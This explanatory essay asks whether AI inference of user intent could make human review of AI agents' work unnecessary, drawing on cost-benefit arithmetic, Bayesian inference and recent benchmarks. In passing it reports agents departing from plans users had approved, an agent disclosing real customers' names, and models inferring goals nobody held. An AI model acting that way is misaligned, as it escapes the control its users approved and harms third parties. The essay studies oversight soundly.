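# Could AI learn what users want well enough to make human review unnecessary?

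## What human review does and when it is worth its cost

In human review of AI work, a person checks what an AI system has produced or proposes to do before it takes effect or anyone relies on it. Examples include a lawyer reading an AI-drafted contract before signing it and a programmer reading a proposed code change before merging it. The practice has become disputed because of agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have already sent an email or moved money by the time someone notices a mistake.

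Some people in the industry expect that AI systems will soon anticipate their users' goals so well that nobody will need to check what they produce. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, suggested that the industry's promise to keep people involved could end up as a placeholder. In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny guessed that within a month Claude Code users might no longer need to ask it for a plan.

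The forecast conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that people will stop reviewing, that they will lose nothing on balance by stopping, and that they will lose nothing because the system knows what they want.

People can stop reviewing work that still needs it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI-drafted brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. In a survey of working habits, the second analyst would count as evidence that review is disappearing, even though the two wrong figures would still be in the brief. Review can also become unnecessary when the AI is no better at understanding its user, for example because mistakes are trivial to undo or a test catches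 them with less effort than a person would. And even a system that has learned exactly what its user wants can make arithmetic mistakes.

### Three points at which a person can step in

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to prepare the third-quarter sales report and send it to the firm's clients. The manager's intent is the result the manager wants, including limits and preferences that the request leaves out. "Sales" could mean orders booked or payments received, and "clients" could mean everyone in the address book or only those with a current contract. The request is underspecified, meaning that even with its context it fits more than one intended result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that the same words can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. If last quarter's report were in the same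 folder, the agent might have all the information it needs.

The manager can review this job at three points:

- **Plan approval** comes before the work starts. The agent proposes to pull invoices from the accounting system, chart them by region and email the result to every address on file, and the manager accepts or rejects that approach.
- **Action approval** comes during the work. The agent stops before a single step, such as sending the email, and the manager says yes or no.
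- **Output review** comes when the work is finished. The manager reads the report itself.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has all three. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an employee who asks the agent to book a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in the agent's plan, approves the booking when the agent reaches it, and afterwards traces the agent's steps to make sure it booked the right shuttle. The paper argues for reviewing the plan first because an agent may work for minutes or hours, and a misunderstanding is much easier to clear up before that work than after it.

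None of these can stand in for the others. A plan to "total the invoices by region" looks the same whether or not the agent will later count the refunds twice. A manager who approves the sending of an email without opening the attachment has approved very little. Plan approval also depends on the agent keeping to the plan, and users complain that agents don't. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623. Departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved, made up 11.5% of them. (People post about what annoys them, so this is a share of complaints and gives no rate of failure.)

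The distinction also matters when judging whether review is disappearing. Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, describes a mode in which an engineer approves the plan and the agent then makes each edit without asking. Under its guidance, this mode becomes the default for routine work once the safeguards are mature, and engineers shift from watching individual actions to reviewing what the agent has made after a longer session. Someone who counted only approval clicks in such a team would conclude that human review had collapsed, although much of it would have moved to the finished work.

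### What a reviewer is there to catch

The forecast is mostly about intent errors, which are failures that happen because the system aimed at the wrong result. If the manager wanted payments received and the agent reported orders booked, that is an intent error, even if the agent did the arithmetic carefully. An execution error happens when the system aims at the right result but fails to achieve it, for example when the agent sets out to report payments received but leaves out a region.

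It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent misread a request or understood it and picked the wrong tool. She and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls the tool that sends him money. Either error would produce the same payment. *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing failed agent runs, addresses this by having the examiner compare the agent's goal with the user's, and by treating missed or unnecessary steps as a separate kind of failure. It has another category for runs in which the agent never had the information it needed.

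Studies that sort failures along these lines find many of both kinds. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents on tasks for older adults, reports a manual review of all 63 failed runs of one agent, AutoGLM, on 130 tasks. It attributes 57.1% of the failures to misunderstood intent or the limits of what the agent could do, 33.3% to planning and keeping track of progress, and only 3.2% to misreading the screen or carrying out an action badly. The first category combines two causes, so the share due to misunderstood intent alone must be somewhat lower. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), which covers 604 failed runs by four models on website tasks, intent errors were the largest category for two of the models, at 45.7% of their failures in the online setting. For the other two, the largest category was failure to match the user's description to the right item on the page, at 50.0%. The mix evidently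 depends on the model and the task. Neither study supports the idea that nearly all failures are misunderstandings, which would have to be true for better understanding alone to make review unnecessary.

Review also protects people who never made a request. One of the clients in the example may not want its order volumes in a document that goes to its competitors, so an agent could do exactly what the manager intended and still harm that client. One Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues was surprised when an agent answered with actual customers' names and reservation times. In a much larger case, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts how MIDAS accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. The people harmed by the lack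 of review were not the ones who had decided to do without it. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a dreadful record for a reviewed process.

Seeing a result can change what the reviewer wants. A manager may open a report that matches the request and only then realize that a breakdown by product would be more useful. An AI that knew everything the manager wanted beforehand would not necessarily know what the manager would want after seeing the report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that some of the twelve technology-firm employees using Magentic-UI changed the plan after the agent gave its first "final" answer.

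Finally, review settles who is responsible for the result. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes "release work", the labor of making an AI-assisted draft safe to show a client. This often involved tracing claims back to sources and deciding what could not be left to the tool. Participants felt that their effort had shifted from writing text to being accountable for it. Software practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) likewise expected people to keep reviewing code despite automation, partly for legal reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in an automated process may fill, including protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing decisions down and taking the blame. Only some of these roles concern accuracy, so greater accuracy cannot make all of them unnecessary.

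### When review pays

For the jobs that do concern accuracy, a short calculation shows when review is worth having. Let q be the chance of an intent error, and let e be the chance of an execution error when the system has understood the request. The work is right only if the system avoids both, so the chance of failure is

p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e).

Let L be the loss that a caught error would have caused, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the user pays c for certain and still suffers the errors that slip through, for a total of c + (1 − d) × p × L. The second sum is smaller than the first exactly when

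p × d × L > c.

The idea comes from factory inspection. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, traces it to the quality-control theorist W. E. Deming, who argued in 1986 that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the defective fraction exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one. This is the rule above with a perfect inspector (d = 1). Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. That rule also accounts for the errors that remain after review.

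Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent misreads 5% of requests and carries out 3% of the rest incorrectly. The reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each review takes $20 worth of someone's time. The probability of an error is then p = 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.85%, so review is worth its cost when an error would cost more than 20 ÷ (0.0785 × 0.6), or about $425. Now suppose the agent never misreads a request and everything else stays the same.

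| Illustrative case | q | e | Chance of failure | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes both kinds of error | 5% | 3% | 7.85% | about $425 |
| Agent always knows the intent | 0% | 3% | 3% | about $1,111 |
| Agent always executes correctly | 5% | 0% | 5% | about $667 |

If the AI knew users' intent perfectly, outputs with stakes between $425 and $1,111 would no longer be worth reviewing. That could be many outputs, and it is the part of the forecast that the arithmetic supports. Outputs with higher stakes would still be worth reviewing. If a failure in the sales report could lose the firm a $50,000 account, the manager would do better to skip review only if the chance of failure from all causes fell below about 1 in 1,500.

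The cost of a review matters as much as the error rate. If good layout and links to the source figures cut that cost from $20 to under $8, the threshold for reviewing an AI that reads intent perfectly would fall back to about its original level. With better tools, people could therefore end up reviewing as many outputs as before, but faster.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses one catch rate and one loss for both kinds of error, which is rarely right. A manager who knows what they wanted may quickly spot a misread request but miss a wrong digit. Suppose, again for illustration, that the manager catches 90% of intent errors and 30% of execution errors. Review is then worth its cost when the loss from an error exceeds about $373 with the original agent, or about $2,222 with the perfect intent-reader. Knowledge of intent would therefore weaken the case for this manager's review far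 more than the first calculation implied. It would weaken the case less than that calculation implied if the reviewer were an outside auditor who is good with figures but doesn't know what the manager wanted.

The catch rate also changes as systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the few errors left in very accurate work may be harder to find. This weakens the case for human review at low error rates, but the remaining errors can still do harm. The paper also warns that harmful errors can increase with volume even when accuracy improves. For example, if AI tools triple the number of applications and the agency screening them becomes half as likely to make a mistake on each one, it will still approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

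The loss is the hardest quantity to estimate. Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that damage to a firm's reputation, which is hard to quantify, dominates the cost of a bad part. The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer who skims is making a cost-benefit decision, and shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. The people whose wages the Michigan agency garnished bore the loss themselves. Users who count only their own losses will stop reviewing sooner than if they counted everyone's.

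Lonkar adds that reviewers differ in skill, errors can be correlated, work waits in queues, and reviewers sometimes mistakenly change things that were right. The sum also leaves out what users discover by looking at the work and the value of having someone who is accountable for the result.

It is also hard to know p for a particular piece of work, and an average failure rate is a poor guide if a few outputs carry most of the risk. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four families of models on six document-heavy tasks from financial services and calculated how much of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors under 1%. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, the reviewer had to inspect all of the output, having no way to tell which parts were safe to skip. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and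 the error limit held in 17 of 20 setups. The tasks came with explicit instructions, so the need for checking had little to do with guessing what users wanted.

Lijo's model also lets the worker choose how long to check. If it takes an average of five minutes to find a defect, ten minutes to repair it and ten hours to deal with one that is missed, checking takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. At high enough error rates, a worker who believes the tool errs a tenth as often as it really does will appear to save about 12 minutes per task but actually lose 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra defects. The worker also has to find out the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85% for one kind of task, someone must check 352 of the tool's drafts on such tasks and find no defects.

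## Inferring what users want but have not said

The chance of an intent error, q in the calculation above, depends on how well a system can infer what a request leaves out. The forecast that review will disappear assumes that AI systems will soon rarely guess wrong. The accuracy they can reach depends on the evidence they have and the assumptions they use to interpret it.

### Weighing candidate goals

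The system starts with the request and any other information it can access, which may include earlier conversations, stored notes about the user, files, email and, in some products, a record of on-screen activity. It also needs a list of goals the user might have. It ranks these by how common each goal is and how well it would explain the evidence. The system can then act on the most probable goal, make something that serves several goals (a report with both sales figures, for instance) or ask the user.

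Bayes' rule describes how to do the weighing. For a candidate goal g and evidence e,

P(g | e) = P(e | g) × P(g) ÷ Σ P(e | g′) × P(g′).

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone looks at the evidence. P(e | g) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if g is what the user wants. The sum runs over every candidate goal g′, so that the probabilities of the goals given the evidence add up to 1.

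Suppose 70% of managers who ask for a sales report want it to count orders booked, and 30% want it to count payments received. The agent finds two clues. Last quarter's report counted payments received, and the manager opened a list of bank receipts shortly before making the request.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of the old report using payments | Likelihood of opening the receipts | Product | Result |
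|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.144 | 91% |
| Orders booked | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 9% |

The old report alone raises the probability of "payments received" from 30% to 77%, and adding the receipts raises it to 91%. The agent should now total the payments, but it will still misread about one such request in eleven. If it also makes mistakes in carrying out 3% of the requests it understands, and the reviewer is the same as before, review is worth paying for whenever an error would cost more than about $287. Although the clues reversed the agent's first guess, the manager has more reason to check this report than one from the agent in the earlier example, which misread 5% of requests.

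The 91% could also be wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the clues are independent once the goal is fixed. If the manager opened the receipts only because they were in the same folder as the old report, that clue adds nothing and the right figure is 77%. A worse problem is that the manager's real goal may be missing from the list. If the manager wants payments minus refunds and the list doesn't include it, the formula will still divide 100% among the goals that are listed.

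A language model does not usually write out such a calculation before answering, but the rule still helps explain why an inference failed. The evidence may have been missing, the prior may not have fitted this user, or the system may have misjudged how people with a given goal behave.

### Reading preferences from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning was the first attempt to have machines infer what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system learns behavior that scores well. The inverse problem starts with the behavior and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this early work looked for the reward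 function under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. For example, a commuter might drive along the coast every morning although the motorway is ten minutes faster. That choice is a mistake if the reward function counts only minutes, but it may be the best one if the function also counts scenery, so the method would favor the explanation that includes scenery.

Real people make mistakes, and later methods allowed for this by assuming that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

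P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action).

A person is then about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option over another if it is worth one unit more. This supplies the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires, and an occasional mistake no longer spoils the inference, though a repeated one still does. Suppose an error in the manager's spreadsheet template leaves refunds out of every report. An observer who treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that the manager wants refunds left out, and will become more certain with every report.

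Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, all the reasoning, good and bad, that turns preferences into behavior. The behavior is p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Any reward function at all will fit, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. The strangest case is the exact reverse of the truth. Define a planner −p that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

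(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. More observation cannot distinguish the two, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's behavior perfectly. Without any assumptions about how rational the person is, the observer also can't limit its losses by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes its losses at least half the worst possible.

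Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simpler one, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person's only wish, at every moment, is to do exactly what they are doing. Both need little more than a description of the behavior. A realistic explanation has to include facts about human error, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.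 It is therefore probably longer. (They argue for this last step without proving it, and the results also require a programming language that nobody has rigged to make one answer short.)

The theorem still allows inference that combines behavior with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share such assumptions.

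In practice, an assistant will have more trouble choosing between plausible explanations of a user's behavior than ruling out absurd ones, such as that the sales manager hates sales. A user who approves every draft within seconds may be happy with the drafts or may be in a hurry. An assistant that learned from approvals would take Lijo's second analyst, who missed the errors in the draft, to be satisfied, and would learn to produce more drafts of the same kind.

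### Assumptions learned from human writing

Language models may already have the assumptions that the theorem calls for. Novels, advice columns and complaints to customer service are full of people explaining what someone wanted and how it went wrong. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text plays such a large part in its training. A model with this background would dismiss the reversed manager at once. It would also know that "I meant payments" normally corrects a misunderstanding. (Speech is behavior too, so the theorem covers it, but a language model has seen a great deal of speech being interpreted.)

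This is a good answer to the theorem, but it may not be enough for an assistant. A model learns about people in general from human writing, but an assistant works for one particular person. When it has little evidence about that person, its prior will determine what it does. One way to test how much this prior can supply is to remove a detail from a request and see whether the system fills it in.

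Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, did this with deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They first studied what people leave out in practice. Over two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu. If a report disappointed them, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied. In 176 of the 203 resulting pairs of initial and final queries, the final query added information. Of those 176 initial queries, 45% left out the scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% left out a preference about the answer. Some lacked more than one of these.

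Those 176 pairs make up 87% of the sample, but they are better evidence of the kinds of things people omit than of how often they omit them. The sample came from only three researchers, all early in their careers, who shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt. They may also have changed their minds about what they wanted after reading a report.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, using a language model to rewrite them and checking the results by hand. They call the whole framework UNDERSPEC-DR. They gave both the complete and the reduced questions to three agents: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report against the needs expressed in the complete question. On ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks, the average scores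 out of 1 were as follows.

| Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

On the other two benchmarks, removing everything cut the scores by between 26% and 53%. Losing only the scope or the terms usually did significant damage too, though GPT-5.4 showed no significant loss from either on ScholarQA-Bench. Losing the preferences mattered less, and often not significantly. (Few of the ResearchQA questions stated any preferences, so that column rests on just 27 of them.)

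Removing everything did not significantly change how well the citations held up. The share of cited sources that supported the claims attached to them went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Wen and colleagues left Tongyi DeepResearch out of this comparison because it does not give explicit citations. A reviewer who checked sources, a sensible way to look for execution errors, would therefore get no warning that a report had answered the wrong question.

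The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. On ResearchQA questions with everything removed, this was true of 74% of GPT-5.4's answers, 87% of DR Tulu's and 93% of Tongyi DeepResearch's. On DeepResearch Bench, the figures were 55%, 48% and 80%. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions, perhaps because agents tend to notice only the larger gaps.

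The agents' searches suggest where their guesses came from. Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in each search came from the user's question, earlier searches or documents the agent had already found. When the researchers removed the question's scope or made its terms vaguer, the share of words that came from none of these sources generally rose. Those words most likely came from the model's training, which is also the presumed source of its assumptions about people.

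Sometimes the guesses were right. When the severity was removed from a question about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and got full marks, presumably because the literature on the drug deals with them anyway. But when the operation was removed from a question about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In both cases DR Tulu answered with what is usual for the topic, which restored the missing detail only when the user wanted the usual thing.

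This counts against the idea that general knowledge of people is enough. But the agents in the experiment had no files, calendar or past conversations to consult, so the result is weak evidence about assistants that know their users. An agent with access to a throat surgeon's appointments might have guessed the tonsillectomy. The most heavily reduced questions may also have contained too little for anyone to recover the original. If so, a more intelligent model would do no better without more evidence.

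### When the user is mistaken

Even with plenty of evidence about a user, an AI can still misjudge what they want if the user acts on false beliefs. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a person who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and overdraws it. The user did want the rent paid, but left out the date and the card because they took both for granted.

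They turned this into a test using five standard types of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each puzzle, a simulated human has several goals but tells the robot only some of them. The human also has false beliefs about the starting situation and makes a plan based on them. A language model sees the plan, the human's beliefs, the real situation and the stated goals, and has to name all the goals.

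The plan narrows the possible goals, since every goal must be part of the situation the human expects at the end. But that situation also includes by-products, and nothing indicates which parts the human cares about. This is a small-scale example of the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Knowledge of what people usually want was little help because the puzzle generator picked the goals at random.

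Sikes and Sreedharan tested the open-weight models Gemma-4-26B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download and run. Many of the Llama and Mistral runs exceeded the limits on time or text length. Qwen did best. With the better of two prompts, it found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle, but it named the exact set in only 15% to 56% of puzzles. Gemma found 30% to 49% of the hidden goals and named the exact set in 8% to 32% of puzzles.

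The models also inferred goals that the human did not have. In the block puzzles, 82% of Mistral's answers included at least one such goal. If an agent acts on what it infers, an invented goal may do more harm than a missing one, because it leads to work that nobody asked for. None of the models asked a question unless prompted to. After the models questioned another model that played the human, Gemma's share of fully correct answers in the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share in the puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%.

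These are fairly small models working on puzzles in a formal language, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a leading assistant would handle an email. But a better model would not remove the difficulty, because when two sets of goals lead to the same plan, even a perfect reasoner needs further evidence to tell them apart.

### Learning about one person

Developers try to supply that evidence with a user model, a stored description of a particular person that the system uses and updates. Older user models usually covered a single application, such as a music player's record of what someone had listened to. Omar Shaikh and colleagues described a much broader kind in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). Their system turns screenshots and other traces of what someone does on a computer into statements about that person, each with a level of confidence. From messages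 with a friend, for instance, it might infer that the user is preparing to attend a wedding. When new observations come in, it retrieves related statements and revises them. The team also built an assistant that used these statements to suggest and carry out tasks the user had not requested.

By 2026, assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent had long-term memory and could work in the background. The benchmark *Claw-Anything* (2026) tests such assistants on 200 tasks, each set in the digital life of an invented person. A language model simulates more than three months of that person's activity across email, calendars, finance apps and other services, and adds discarded drafts, irrelevant events and contradictory information. Each task comes with about 190,000 words of records and draws on ten services on average.

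Some tasks require information about the individual user. In one recurring pattern, the calendar and other official sources show nothing wrong but chat messages reveal a problem, and the right response depends on whom the user trusts. A delivery rider may trust a message from other riders over the navigation app, whereas an executive may give an informal message less weight than a secretary's confirmation. In Bayesian terms, the same evidence has a different likelihood for different people.

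GPT-5.5 did best of the models tested, completing 34.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 31.8%. These models date from spring 2026 and developers have released stronger ones since, so the scores indicate how hard the problem was then, not the most that AI could achieve.

In a separate comparison, agents completed 25.9% of the tasks that a user had requested and 6.7% of those that called for unprompted help. The researchers do not name the model behind these figures. For unprompted help, the agent checks the user's digital surroundings from time to time and has to recommend something useful. Inferring what the user wants is harder in this case because no request narrows down the possible goals, and the user may always want to be left alone. Unprompted help is also close to what the forecast describes, since a system that anticipates its users' goals would presumably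 not need them to ask.

On tasks that depended on the activity logs, success fell from 21% to zero when the researchers removed the logs. But the agents performed worse when the logs were longer or contained more irrelevant events. An irrelevant event is equally likely whatever the user wants, so under Bayes' rule it should not change an agent's estimate of what the user wants. The agents evidently could not ignore such events reliably. Giving an assistant access to more of someone's life therefore makes more tasks possible but makes each of them harder, and it also reduces the person's privacy.

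The low scores include execution errors, so they are not a measure of intent errors alone. The most common failure in *Claw-Anything* was that an agent found the relevant context but did not manage to act on it, and much of that is execution error by the definitions used here. GPT-5.5 completed 53.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 20% in all three, so on about a third of the tasks it succeeded in one run and failed in another with the same evidence available.

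When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 1,500 successful runs through other simulated lives, its success rate rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5. The ability to use this sort of context evidently responds well to training, which supports the people who expect fast progress. It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to real users, because the same process generated the training tasks and the test. The simulated users' wishes are also simpler than real ones in one respect, since a language model wrote them down in advance along with the means of grading them. *UniClawBench* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes recent tests of proactive agents for still relying on fixed answers or a single exchange with the user.

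In an example from *π-Bench* (2026), another test of personal assistants, an assistant had a fair picture of its user's general tastes but did not work out what the user wanted that day. It had to pick out the papers its user would care about from a batch of 49 research papers. It selected papers that matched the user's broad interests, such as models that work with both images and text, but the user wanted the ones related to OpenClaw. The assistant listed three of those as soon as the user asked, so it had been able to recognize them all along.

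A complete user model would not always make review unnecessary, because it might show that the user wants to check the work himself. *Claw-Anything* includes a fictional construction engineer who refuses to sign off on answers to technical queries unless he has personally walked through them on site.

### What developers tell their models about intent

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should read requests. In Anthropic's, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider several layers of what a person wants. Immediate desires are the specific results the person asks for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Final goals are the reasons behind the request.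 A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it sees, though it need not fix them.

The constitution also covers "background desiderata", unstated standards that a response should meet, such as staying in the programming language the user is already using. People might not mention these even if asked to explain their goals, so a system that asked plenty of questions would still have to infer some of what its user wants.

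Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In the sales example, the most plausible interpretation has a probability of 91%. Claude must judge whether the remaining 9% makes the request genuinely ambiguous, and a sensible answer would depend on how much harm a wrong report could do. The constitution also limits how Claude may act on its inferences. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it the user's way.

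OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made "faithfulness to human intent" the document's foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models which take more consequential actions must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

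Neither company presents better reading of intent as a replacement for human control. OpenAI wants its models to remain faithful to human oversight as well as to intent. Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to prioritize supporting appropriate oversight over its other values, because imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. This kind of oversight mainly means that people can correct or stop an AI system, so it would not require anyone to read each sales report.

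The documents state the developers' aims, and their models fall short of them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model or a human reader what to do in a difficult case.

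## Knowing when the user's intent is uncertain

If an assistant reads 95% of requests correctly, its user still can't tell which 5% it got wrong. Suppose a manager delegates 1,000 jobs and the assistant misreads 50. If the assistant marks 100 jobs as doubtful, including 45 of the misread ones, the manager can check those 100 and skip the other 900, missing only 5 misread jobs. If the marks are no better than chance, checking 100 jobs will turn up about 5 of the 50. The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, but the manager can safely skip most of the checking only in the first.

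### What a system can be unsure about

An agent may be unsure of the user's goal, the facts, or its own ability, and each kind of doubt calls for a different response. If an agent preparing a sales report doesn't know whether "sales" means orders or payments, it should ask the manager or look for more evidence of what the manager wants. If it knows the manager wants payments but not whether the bank has posted the latest ones, it should look that up. If it knows both but is still unlikely to get the figures out of the accounting software, it should have the result checked or hand the job to someone else.

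*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar division. Statisticians traditionally separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The survey pairs ambiguous requests with clarifying questions, and missing knowledge with retrieval or deferral. It adds sources of uncertainty that arise only when a system acts over many steps, such as unreliable tools and early mistakes that spread. A single confidence score mixes all of these, so a low score doesn't show what to do next. The robot system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) already distinguishes an ambiguous instruction, which it should ask about, from a task it can't yet do, which it has to learn.

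Some gaps in a request are also easier to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which the goal, context or constraints were missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint rarely stops an agent from finishing. For example, an agent that nobody has told to leave out former clients can email them all without meeting any obstacle, so completing a task without problems is poor evidence that the agent understood the request.

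### Comparing confidence with results

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a system is well calibrated, the interpretations it holds with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

P(right | confidence = p) = p.

To measure calibration, researchers group cases by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests.

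| Stated confidence | Requests | Read correctly | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the cases. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.5 points.

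The same table shows how the error rate falls when a person handles the least certain requests. The system misreads 22% of all the requests. If it passes the 200 at 60% confidence to a person, it misreads 17.5% of the 800 it keeps. If it also passes on the 300 at 80%, it misreads 10% of the remaining 500, twice the 5% that their "95%" label implies.

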